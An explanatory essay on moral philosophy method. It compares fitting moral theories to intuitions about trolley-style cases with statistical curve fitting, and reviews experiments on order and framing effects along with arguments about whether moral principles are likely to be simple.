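# Fitting Moral Theories to Intuitions: Overfitting, Underfitting and the Case for Simple Principles

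## What it means to fit a moral theory to judgments about cases

Moral philosophers who want a general account of right and wrong usually start from verdicts they already hold about particular acts. They look for principles that imply those verdicts, then test the principles on further cases. Scientists do something similar when they draw a curve through measurements. Statisticians know that such a curve can be too crude for the measurements, or can follow them so closely that it reproduces their errors. Since 2002 an economist and a handful of philosophers have argued that philosophical theories, including moral theories, can fail in the same two ways.

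A *case judgment* is a verdict, not derived from a theory, that some act in a described situation is right or wrong. Philosophers often call it an intuition. A *principle* is a general statement of what makes acts right or wrong, or outcomes good or bad. A *moral theory* is a set of principles that yields verdicts across many cases. *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics* presents a widely shared picture on which a moral theory must also explain those verdicts.

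### Three cases

In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. In Transplant, five patients will die without new organs, and a doctor could save them all by killing one healthy patient and giving them his organs.

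Philippa Foot wrote about the driver of a runaway tram in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson added the bridge case in 1976 and the bystander at the switch in 1985. Philosophers have devised many more cases since. In the 2025 paper *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers counts 25 under "trolley problem" in the index of a single book by Frances Kamm, many with their own variants.

Most people think that the bystander may throw the switch, that he may not push the man, and that the doctor may not kill the patient. Each act would kill one person and save five, so the principle "act so that the fewest people die" matches the judgment about Switch but conflicts with the other two. One way to repair the principle is to add a clause (a separate condition or exception) that forbids killing a person as the means of saving others. The clause rules out pushing the man in Footbridge, because his body stops the trolley,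 and killing the patient in Transplant, because his organs save the five. It allows throwing the switch, because that rescue would work just as well with nobody on the side track. With the clause, the theory matches all three judgments.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually fit a moral theory to judgments about cases by a method called *reflective equilibrium*. They collect case judgments, find principles that account for most of them, and then revise principles and judgments against each other until they agree. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic and induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his account, people amend a rule when it allows an inference they cannot accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls had proposed a similar procedure for ethics in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics"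 (1951), and he gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls thought these judgments were open to question. He set aside those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, quotes him as acknowledging that even the remaining judgments are subject to "certain irregularities and distortions". Rawls thought a person may well revise a judgment to fit a principle, especially after finding an explanation of how the judgment went wrong.

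The method requires principles and judgments to agree in the end, but it has no rule for which should give way when they conflict. Two people can begin with the same three judgments and disagree about Footbridge, where one adds the clause about means and the other concludes that pushing the man is right after all. Hanson thinks they disagree because they expect different amounts of error in case judgments and began with different views about which principles were likely to be true. Expected error and prior views both have counterparts in statistics, which is why curve fitting looked useful to him.

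### Curves, points and error

Suppose someone measures a quantity y at five values of another quantity x. The true relation, unknown to them, is y = 2x, but the instrument alternately reads one unit too high and one unit too low. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it gives 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11 instead of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The task is to find an equation that predicts y at unmeasured values of x.

The simplest candidate is a flat line, which gives the same y for every x. A sloping straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. Polynomials add a constant to powers of x (x, x², x³ and so on), each multiplied by an adjustable number. For any n points with different values of x, some polynomial with n adjustable numbers, counting the constant, and no power higher than n − 1 passes exactly through all of them. For these five points it is y = 2x + 1 − (8/3)(x − 3)² + (2/3)(x − 3)⁴. The table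 compares it with the flat line and the sloping line that fit the readings best by least squares.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Average miss on the five readings | Prediction at x = 6 (truth: 12) | Prediction at x = 7 (truth: 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line, y = 6.2 | 1 | 2.56 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Straight line, y = 2x + 0.2 | 2 | 0.96 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| Polynomial through every point | 5 | 0 | 43 | 143 |

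The flat line *underfits* the data because it is too simple to capture a real pattern, here that y rises with x. The polynomial *overfits* because it is flexible enough to capture the errors in the data, so it predicts new cases badly. The straight line misses every reading but predicts the next two values nearly correctly.

Errors that alternate in sign produce the polynomial's largest miss at x = 6, and a different arrangement would have produced a smaller one. But the problem is general. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, points out that a curve through every reading is wrong wherever a reading is wrong, so new readings will almost certainly fall off it. One can then fit a new polynomial with more adjustable numbers through the old and new points together. It will usually behave quite differently from the last one, and the next readings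 will fall off it too, so the successive polynomials may never converge.

Williamson adds that a curve passing through every point hides errors in the data. A badly mistaken reading stands out against a straight line, so somebody can go back and check it, but it looks like all the others when the polynomial passes through it.

The kind of error also matters a lot. *Noise* is error that varies at random from one reading to the next. Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, illustrates it with a compass that can be off by as much as 90 degrees, but as often to one side as to the other. Anyone who watches it for long enough can find north by averaging the readings. But if somebody takes one reading from that compass and resets the needle to wobble around that reading, the average will settle on the wrong direction. This second kind of error, which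 pushes many readings the same way, is *shared bias*, and collecting more readings does not cancel it.

### From curves to moral theories

Beckstead's dissertation contains a table that matches each part of a curve-fitting problem with a part of moral inquiry. His scientific example is a dropped ball. A condensed version of the table follows.

| Element | Dropped ball | Moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|
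| Hypotheses about the phenomenon | Possible paths of the ball | Moral theories, such as versions of utilitarianism, Kantianism, contractualism and pluralistic deontology |
| Hypotheses about error | Position readings are right on average and within an inch 95% of the time | Accounts of what led people astray in the past, of cognitive and moral biases, and of why judgments about important cases conflict |
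| Observations | Recorded positions at recorded times | Intuitions about cases or general principles, and anything else relevant |
| Background theory | The ball moves continuously and never bounces above its starting height | Views about the nature of morality, and moral views already held |

Utilitarianism is roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Kantian theories rest on respect for persons, and contractualist theories on principles that people could reasonably agree to. Pluralistic deontology rests on several duties that no single principle unites.

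A moral theory can play the role of the curve in curve fitting without looking like a line on a graph. For Hanson, a set of principles need only determine which acts are right, and how these vary, over some range of circumstances. Beckstead's version is closer to a real graph, with separate axes for total well-being, equality, fairness and the number of people, and another for how good the outcome is. A theory of value is then a surface that gives the goodness of the outcome for each combination of the other four quantities. He grants that nobody could do the full calculation in practice.

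A clause in a moral theory plays the role that an adjustable number plays in a curve. The theory "act so that the fewest people die, except on footbridges and in hospitals" matches the judgments about Switch, Footbridge and Transplant as well as the theory with the clause about means does. But it also implies that the bystander may push the man off a balcony, and that the doctor may kill his patient on a house call. A list of the three verdicts would also fit perfectly, but it would explain nothing and give no verdict on a fourth case. "Act so that the fewest people die", with no exceptions, underfits if the common judgments about Footbridge and Transplant are sound. If those judgments are mistaken, it may be correct, as a straight line can be when the data are noisy. The three cases alone don't settle whether the judgments are sound.

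Moral judgments also contain noise and shared bias. A person's verdict may shift with mood or the order of the cases, and such shifts can average out over many judgments, but a prejudice held by a whole society will not. Beckstead applies this point to the habit of inventing variations on a famous case. If something distorts the judgment about Footbridge, it probably distorts the judgment about every close variant too, and twenty variants then add almost nothing to the evidence from one.

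Writers disagree about how literally to take the mapping. Hanson calls it a useful comparison, and Williamson, writing about philosophy in general, calls his own version an analogy. Beckstead says that the analysis "carries over literally". He treats case judgments as a kind of data that should raise or lower confidence in a moral theory by the same rules that apply to a scientific hypothesis.

He considers the objection that moral philosophy proceeds by thought alone and so needs standards of its own. He replies that mathematics also proceeds by thought alone, yet ordinary reasoning about error applies to it. For example, a person might be unable to prove that every differentiable function is continuous (roughly, that every smooth curve is unbroken) but have a fallible test for whether a given function is continuous. If the test errs 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the person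 can run it a hundred times, get about eighty results of "continuous", and be very sure of the answer. If the test makes the same mistake every time on certain kinds of function, repeating it doesn't help.

This seems right as a reply to that objection, but it does less to show that case judgments resemble the continuity test. Every function is either continuous or not, so the test can give a wrong answer. The literal reading requires moral questions to have correct answers of this kind too, which philosophers dispute. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realists deny this. Powers assumes realism for simplicity, but suspects that the worry about overfitting could still apply without it.

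### How the idea developed

In a 2002 paper on medicine, Hanson argued that evolution had shaped common intuitions about health care to serve old loyalties, and he used the curve-fitting picture to recommend relying more on intuitions from other areas. Beckstead credits Hanson with the insight and, in 2013, extended it into a method for moral philosophy as a whole. He did so to defend a conclusion most people find hard to believe, that what matters most is how present actions affect the very distant future.

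Theorists of knowledge had a parallel debate. For a long time many philosophers would have defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963 persuaded most of them otherwise. In a similar case, someone reads the right time off a clock that happens to have stopped at that time. The belief is true and justified, yet it hardly seems to be knowledge. Weatherson (2003), in *What good are counterexamples?*, argued that such intuitions may deserve less trust than a simple and largely successful theory. Jonathan Weinberg (2017), in the chapter *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, quoted Hanson and put the point in terms of noise. He concluded that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief remains a live hypothesis, but did not claim that it is true.

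Williamson accused philosophy in general of overfitting, first in a lecture, *Degrees of Freedom* (2021), and then in the book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), which includes the argument about polynomials. But he rejects the attempt to rescue the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because he finds signs of overfitting in that definition too. So two philosophers can agree that philosophy overfits and still disagree about which theory this favors.

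Powers brought the idea back to ethics in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, recommending that philosophers be more selective about which cases they fit theories to and use simplicity only to break ties. The paper presents the worry as new to normative ethics, which is too strong given Hanson and Beckstead's earlier work.

### The steps of the work

The procedure for fitting a moral theory has the steps below. In practice people go back and forth among them, as reflective equilibrium requires.

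1. Gather case judgments from a wide range of situations, including ordinary ones.
2. Estimate how much error the judgments contain, and how much of it is shared bias.
3. Decide, before looking at the fit, how much more probable a simple theory is than a complicated one.
4. Compare rival theories, weighing how well each matches the judgments against the number of clauses it needs.
5. Where the best theory still clashes with a judgment, either add an exception or keep the theory and accept the unwelcome verdict, which philosophers call biting the bullet.
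6. Test the theory on held-out cases, which played no part in building it.
7. Decide how far to trust it in situations unlike any of those that supplied the judgments.

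## Gathering judgments about cases and estimating their error

Fitting a moral theory starts with collecting judgments about cases and estimating how often they are wrong. Williamson compares a verdict on an imaginary case to an attempted measurement, because it is an attempt to determine whether a claim about the case is true, and it can fail. Some of the judgments are therefore false, and nobody knows in advance which. Excluding the kinds of judgment that Rawls distrusted will remove some of the false ones, but calm, confident and disinterested people also make errors.

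### What more data can and cannot cure

Suppose that Beckstead's compass is equally likely to point in any direction from 90 degrees west to 90 degrees east of north. The typical (root mean square) error of one reading is then about 52 degrees. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the average of n independent readings has a typical error of about 52/√n degrees.

After the compass was reset to one of its old readings, every new reading contains that old reading's error plus a new one. If the new errors are as large as before, the average of n readings has a typical error of √(52² + 52²/n), which never falls below 52.

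| Readings averaged | Typical error, original compass | Typical error, reset compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52° | 73° |
| 100 | 5.2° | 52° |
| 10,000 | 0.5° | 52° |

Suppose someone resets a compass to match a single reading of another compass. Ten thousand readings of the reset compass would establish very precisely where its needle tends to point, but they would provide no more information about north than the single reading of the original.

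Yes-or-no verdicts work the same way. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If they are all right or wrong together because they share the same faulty way of judging, the majority will be right 60% of the time, however many people take part. Experiments can partly test whether errors are independent by changing something that should make no moral difference and recording whether the verdicts change.

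### Experiments on order and wording

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people see moral cases changes their judgments. They gave scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected all three groups about equally. People who saw Switch first tended to accept throwing the switch and then condemn pushing the man in Footbridge, while people who saw Footbridge first condemned the push and then often rated throwing the switch just as bad.

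Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a second, more demanding study in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). The respondents were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either a version of Footbridge or a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim into the runaway vehicle's path.

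| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch changed the most with the order of the cases, from mildly good to slightly worse than neutral. Respondents gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. Philosophers' ratings were no more stable than other academics', and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference.

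The experimenters also tested the effect of wording, using a choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half the respondents read the outcomes as numbers of people saved, and half as numbers of deaths. Some respondents read a parallel story about a nuclear accident first. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read described people saved, and 79% chose it when that story described deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combine experiments of this kind on moral questions in a meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*.

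Some philosophers had dismissed earlier results of this sort because the subjects had no philosophical training, a reply that *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, calls the expertise defense. The 2015 study partly tested this reply. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the respondents to reflect, weigh arguments on both sides, and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

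Philosophers have more faith in their training than these results warrant. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries and found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of ethics against the experiments, arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. This objection has some force, because spending ninety-eight seconds alone with a questionnaire isn't much like arguing with colleagues for years. But many of the philosophers in the study had already spent years doing that, and it is hard to see why the benefit would vanish when they answered the questionnaire.

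Psychologists have also proposed that the wording effect isn't a mistake. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", it makes sense to prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second story as much as the first, and should affect experts less if they know that the numbers are exact. They found neither pattern. Both programs also save 200 people on average, so a respondent might think them equally good and let the wording break the tie, which might not be a mistake. Switch is better evidence of moral error because its average rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other.

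The experimenters got a less consistent result when they asked about a principle. The doctrine of double effect, which is closely related to the clause about means, holds roughly that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that in the earlier study 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and only 46% after seeing Footbridge first. When the order of a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. All the philosophers had read the same scenarios by then, so the difference could not come from what they knew.

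The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, which had looked like strong evidence that philosophers choose principles to fit verdicts that order has already shaped. Endorsement was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, a difference well within chance. But only 66 philosophers in the new study were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. There is therefore much better evidence that order influences verdicts about Switch than that it influences principles.

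### What a changing verdict reveals

If the order of the cases is morally irrelevant, and people judge Switch acceptable in one order and wrong in the other, some of them are mistaken. The experiment doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't show exactly how many people would change their minds if the order changed, because each person saw the cases in only one order. The share of respondents who rated Switch and Footbridge alike differed by 21 percentage points between the two orders. That could mean that 21% of people would change in one direction and nobody in the other, or that 30% would change in one direction and 9% in the other.

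Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, disputed the step from such effects to the conclusion that moral intuitions are too unreliable for philosophers to use. On the most favorable reading of the figures above, 79% of people would give the same answer in either order, so their intuitions would still be useful evidence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, objected that experiments comparing different people cannot settle the matter. They tested the same people under different presentations, for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that people's confidence in a verdict can change while the verdict stays the same. This matters for reflective equilibrium, where philosophers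 usually give up a hesitant judgment before a confident one. If their confidence depends on the order of the cases, they may give up the wrong judgment.

Even 79% would measure only stability, and a stable verdict can be wrong every time. Many past moral prejudices were stable and widely shared. The common verdict on Footbridge may also be biased, even though its rating barely moved with order. Averaged over both orders, the ratings were 5.3 for Footbridge, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. In Drop, as in Footbridge, the victim's body stops the vehicle, so the clause about means treats the two cases alike. They differ mainly in that the agent pulls a lever in Drop and pushes with his own hands in Footbridge. That difference accounts for about half of the gap between Footbridge and Switch. Anyone who thinks physical contact is morally irrelevant has to conclude that the verdict on Footbridge,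 the steadiest of the three, contains a sizeable shared bias.

Agreement between groups of people has the same limitation. Williamson reads recent experimental work as showing that philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match those of lay people fairly well, and that most of these verdicts don't depend on ethnicity or gender. If so, the data don't just reflect the tastes of one profession or culture. But he points out that even a verdict shared by all humans may be false.

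Order effects can turn from noise into shared bias if a whole profession learns the cases in the same order. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that this may have happened with looping cases, in which the side track curves back toward the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Most moral philosophers think the bystander may turn the trolley in these cases, which they first met alongside Thomson's version of Switch. When Otsuka showed a class of undergraduates Footbridge and then a looping case of his own, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one in both.

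A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relation between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached.

### Heuristics and error-fragile methods

Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, proposes heuristics as a possible source of shared bias. A heuristic is a mental rule of thumb that is quick, easy and reliable enough to be useful, but not always right. For example, sniffing food usually reveals whether it is still good, but some bad food smells fine. People often apply such rules without noticing, and then mistake the result for something they simply see to be true.

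One of his main examples is the persistence heuristic, which he sums up as "Small changes don't matter". Mary is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her. She takes a step toward him and slaps him. Anyone who hears this will say that she slapped him in London, although her step could have taken her over the city boundary. The rule is nearly always right, and people need it because otherwise they would have to keep rechecking everything they knew. But it predictably fails when small changes add up. Losing one hair does not seem to make a man bald, so someone who applies the rule hair by hair will conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald.

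Heuristics are troublesome for theory-building because nearly everyone shares the most important ones, so they push everyone's verdicts the same way. Taking more care may not help, because a person who thinks harder about a case may simply apply the same heuristic more carefully. Philosophers have a safeguard against individual mistakes, since a verdict becomes standard only if most of the people whose work it affects find it convincing. Williamson compares the shared errors that remain to an experiment that gives the same result in every laboratory because every laboratory copies the same flawed design.

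Williamson's examples mostly concern vague words, conditionals and reports of belief. Beckstead makes the corresponding claim about ethics, that intuitive moral judgments come from unconscious processing whose shortcuts are known to fail in certain circumstances. How much of moral judgment works this way is a question for psychologists. Williamson says his own proposals are also for psychologists to test, and presents them as hypotheses to develop first.

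False verdicts do the most damage when philosophers treat a single counterexample as fatal. Williamson calls such a method *error-fragile*, a term he borrows from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. He imagines scientists who reject a theory for good as soon as anyone reports an observation that conflicts with it. If they found a true theory, they would be likely to reject it because of a faulty observation. He thinks many philosophers work in an uncomfortably similar way, with thought experiments in place of observations.

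Suppose a moral theory is true, and philosophers test it against 50 verdicts, each 95% reliable and independent of the others. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so a philosopher who allows no exceptions has a 92% chance of rejecting the true theory. If the verdicts are 99% reliable, the chance is still 39%. False theories will conflict with some of the verdicts too, so the philosopher may end up rejecting every theory. Adding a clause for each conflicting verdict would avoid this, but at 95% reliability the resulting theory will very likely contain at least one error.

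The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the evidence about heuristics gives reason to doubt. Suppose instead that the 50 verdicts fall into five families of ten similar cases, and that each family is right or wrong as a whole. The chance of any error falls to 23%, though on average two and a half verdicts are still wrong. But when an error does occur, ten verdicts are wrong at once and agree with one another, which makes the error much harder to spot. Somebody may recheck a lone wrong verdict because it looks odd next to the rest, but ten that agree look like a moral pattern that deserves its own clause in the theory.

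Williamson wants methods that let people find and correct their errors. He does not conclude that philosophers should stop using thought experiments, any more than scientists should stop experimenting because instruments fail.

### Which cases to admit

Powers proposes a check at an earlier point, when philosophers decide which cases to fit their theories to. She suggests looking at how the cases are described, because a rule admitting only correct verdicts would amount to telling people to get better at ethics. She thinks philosophers should be most willing to revise a theory in response to cases that a simple recipe can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation.

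Her model is the Gettier cases about knowledge, such as the stopped clock that happens to show the right time. When she explains these cases to undergraduates and gives them five minutes to invent their own, they nearly always succeed, so the cases must have a common structure. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski described it as a recipe: take a belief that would normally be fine, add bad luck that would make it false, then add separate good luck that makes it true. The resulting cases all raise the same question, whether the person has knowledge.

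In ethics, the recipe "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both Switch and Footbridge. Powers doubts that it generates some of Frances Kamm's more elaborate cases. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a runaway trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading toward five people. Turning the trolley sends it into one person, and the collision with that person stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, turning the trolley also kills one person, but the trolley stops the tractor by pressing a switch as it turns. Powers thinks the recipe might need an extra condition about tractors or causal roles to produce these cases. She suggests that if a theory about harming one to save many gives an answer that seems bad in a Tractor Case, the mistake may lie in applying the theory there, and the theory may not need revising.

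Her proposal is only for people who build approximate models of morality, as biologists build models of cells. Anyone looking for an exceptionless moral law has to account for the Tractor Cases, because such a law must hold in every case. She gives no test for when a recipe is too complicated, and allows that some odd cases may matter a great deal for other reasons.

The missing test is a weakness. Turning the trolley in the Tractor Case harms one person and saves five, so on a plain reading her recipe covers it, and excluding it takes a further judgment. The rule also doesn't address error in the verdicts. Switch passes easily, yet its rating changed the most with the order in which the cases were presented. Powers says that the accuracy of moral judgments isn't her main concern, so it would be unfair to call this a failure on her own terms, but her rule cannot replace an estimate of error.

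Defenders of strange cases object more directly that the strangeness serves a purpose. A physicist who wants to know whether weight affects how fast things fall removes the air, though hardly anything falls in a vacuum in ordinary life. Kamm's two cases likewise keep the trolley, the tractor, the five and the one the same, and vary whether hitting the one person is what stops the tractor. If people judge the two cases differently, that factor is a good candidate for the reason. Drop is also an odd case, but without it nobody could have separated the effect of physical contact from that of using someone as a means.

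The reset compass gives this objection some further support. A navigator who cannot use it to find north can still use it to measure how far a ship has turned, because both readings contain the same error, which subtraction removes. Similarly, if strangeness distorts the verdicts on both Tractor Cases equally, the difference between them can be informative even when neither verdict is. This is a reason to use odd cases in matched pairs and to put less weight on a verdict about a single odd case.

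The method works only if the distortion is equal, which is hard to arrange. Schwitzgebel tried to write trolley cases that differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect. He found it nearly impossible to hold constant everything else that might sway people, including how close the agent stands, how gruesome the death is and the order of the deaths. He also remarked that matching the cases more carefully shrinks the difference between the verdicts.

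## Whether the right moral principles are likely to be simple

After collecting case judgments and estimating their error, a philosopher still has to decide how much a theory's simplicity should count in its favor. People may prefer simple theories because they think such theories are more likely to be true, predict new cases better when the judgments contain noise, or are easier to use and to agree on. A simplicity prior expresses the first of these beliefs.

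Someone can believe that simple principles are easier to apply, or that they work better when judgments are unreliable, without believing that morality itself is simple. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is easy to apply and to agree on, though nobody thinks that driving becomes dangerous at exactly 31. And a straight line can be the best guide to future readings even if the true relation is slightly curved, because a few noisy readings aren't enough to estimate the curve accurately. So a philosopher who expects moral truth to be complicated could still have a statistical reason to fit a simple theory to unreliable judgments. To justify a simplicity prior, the philosopher would need a separate reason to think that morality itself is simple.

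Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* calls a set of basic principles simple if it is small and uses few basic moral concepts. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics each have one basic principle. W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) instead lists several basic duties: to keep promises, make amends, return kindnesses, distribute benefits fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but another duty can outweigh it.

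### An argument from probability

The most famous successes of simple theories are in physics, where Newton explained falling objects and the orbits of the planets with a single force of gravity. Philosophers have defended the preference for simple theories in many ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers a priori, naturalistic and statistical defenses. Zhao adapts a probabilistic defense from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who built on an argument by Hans Reichenbach.

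Suppose two students hand in identical essays, and the chance of this is one in ten if they worked together and one in a billion if they worked alone. A teacher who began by thinking it 1,000 times more likely that they worked alone should now think it 100,000 times more likely that they worked together, because one shared cause makes the match far less surprising than two separate causes do.

Zhao makes the same comparison for moral facts. Injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness are all wrong. Pluralists think they are wrong for separate reasons that nothing deeper unites. On a unitary view, they share some feature that makes them wrong, such as typically causing suffering. If there are n kinds of act, and each could be wrong or permissible independently, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of moral facts. If a single feature decides which kinds are wrong, and there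 are m candidate features, there are at most m patterns.

If there are ten kinds of act and 50 candidate features, one of which matches the facts, the actual pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the pluralist view and 1 in 50 on the unitary view. That makes it about 20 times more likely on the unitary view. Someone who first thought pluralism five times as probable as the unitary view should now think the unitary view about four times as probable.

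The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the 50 unitary theories share half the probability and the 1,024 pluralist lists share the other half, each unitary theory starts out about 20 times as probable as each list. If all 1,074 theories instead start out equally probable, the one unitary theory and the one list that fit the facts remain equally probable. So the argument gives a reason to favor simplicity only to people who start out fairly undecided about whether morality has one basis or many. A pluralist may also reject the comparison with coin tosses, because anyone who finds it obvious that injuring people is wrong will not be surprised to find injury on the list.

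Zhao then allows the unitary theory to conflict with some of the case judgments. If judgments are 95% reliable and err independently, each conflict lowers the theory's odds against a rival that matches the judgment by a factor of 19, so a 20-fold advantage would outweigh one conflict. If judgments are only 60% reliable, the factor is 1.5, and the same advantage would outweigh seven conflicts.

For this reason Zhao expects realists to disagree about simple theories, depending on their confidence in ordinary judgments and on their initial expectations. Moral naturalists, who think that moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simplicity because they think nature usually has simple explanations. Non-naturalists place moral facts outside the natural world, so the record of simple explanations in physics gives them little guidance.

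Even a naturalist has to decide which science ethics resembles. Powers points out that biologists know a great deal about how cells work, but that it is at least controversial whether biology has exceptionless laws as physics does. If moral facts are more like facts about living things than facts about gravity, the success of simple laws in physics is weak evidence that there is one basic moral principle.

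Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, doubts more generally that philosophers can borrow scientists' preference for parsimony. He reviews four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science and applies them to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers. He finds that none of the accounts extends naturally to either view, and suggests that in typical philosophical debates parsimony about what exists has no evidential value. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Sober also reached a negative conclusion, and responds to both Huemer and Sober.

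Huemer's examples differ from ethics. Physicalists and nominalists posit fewer kinds of thing, while utilitarians posit fewer basic principles. Rival moral theories also give different verdicts about cases, so evidence about the cases can favor one theory over another. Still, his paper is a good reason not to assume, without a defense in each new subject, that simpler theories are likelier to be true. According to Zhao, Huemer favors extensive revision of common moral beliefs because he thinks many intuitive judgments come from biases and other unreliable processes. A philosopher can therefore distrust intuitions about cases without a strong prior in favor of simple theories.

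### Does every moral difference need an explanation?

Another reason to expect simple principles comes from ethics itself. In *The Limits of Morality*, Shelly Kagan objects to "dangling distinctions", which people treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why they matter. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle about skin color matches all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, but this match doesn't justify the principle.

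A ban on dangling distinctions, meaning distinctions that nobody can explain, immediately rules out the theory "act so that the fewest people die, except on footbridges and in hospitals". It also rules out the clause against killing a person as a means, unless somebody can explain that clause, perhaps by showing that such killings treat people as tools. Kagan applies the ban to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, as part of an argument for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

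Zhao gives three replies. First, many people accept dangling distinctions even after reflection, such as those between friend and stranger or between oneself and others. Second, most people are more certain that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown than they are of any general ban on such distinctions. Third, explanations have to stop somewhere, as Kagan admits. Kagan stops at the distinction between producing the most good and producing less, which nothing further explains.

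The last reply seems decisive against using the ban alone to reach a single principle. Ross stops at seven unexplained duties and Kagan at one, so a defender of Kagan needs a further reason to prefer one to seven, and that reason looks very much like a simplicity prior. But the ban still helps find suspicious clauses. The slaveholder can't explain why skin color matters, so we can criticize his theory by asking him to, even though it fits his judgments perfectly.

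### Ross's duties and the case for one principle

Ross warned against "a hastily reached simplicity" and thought that loyalty to the facts, meaning the main moral convictions of ordinary people, was worth more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he regarded these convictions as the product of many generations of moral reflection and used them to test theories. He considered it self-evident to a mature and attentive person that keeping a promise is prima facie right, as a mathematical axiom is self-evident. Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a philosopher seeks unity of principle.

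The experiments on order and wording barely weaken this claim. They show that order and wording can change verdicts when duties conflict, as in Switch, where helping five people means harming one. Ross claimed certainty only for the general duties, and thought that judgments about what to do in a particular conflict were fallible. Someone can doubt the common verdict on Switch and still believe that harming people counts against an act.

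Critics have called Ross's list of duties an unconnected heap, with no unifying rationale and no ranking to guide people when duties conflict. A defender can reply that the list has more structure than that. Ross derived further duties from the basic ones. For example, he thought the duty to obey the law arises from gratitude for the benefits of living in a country, from an implicit promise to obey, and from the good that the laws do. He also thought that the duty not to harm is generally more binding than the duty to help.

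But the number of duties understates how flexible Ross's theory is, because he doesn't fully rank them. In curve-fitting terms, the weights of the duties are adjustable numbers. If a person may set them afresh in each case, the seven duties can match nearly any combination of verdicts on Switch, Footbridge and Transplant, and will predict very little about the next case. A Rossian who wants to avoid overfitting has to fix at least some of the weights in advance.

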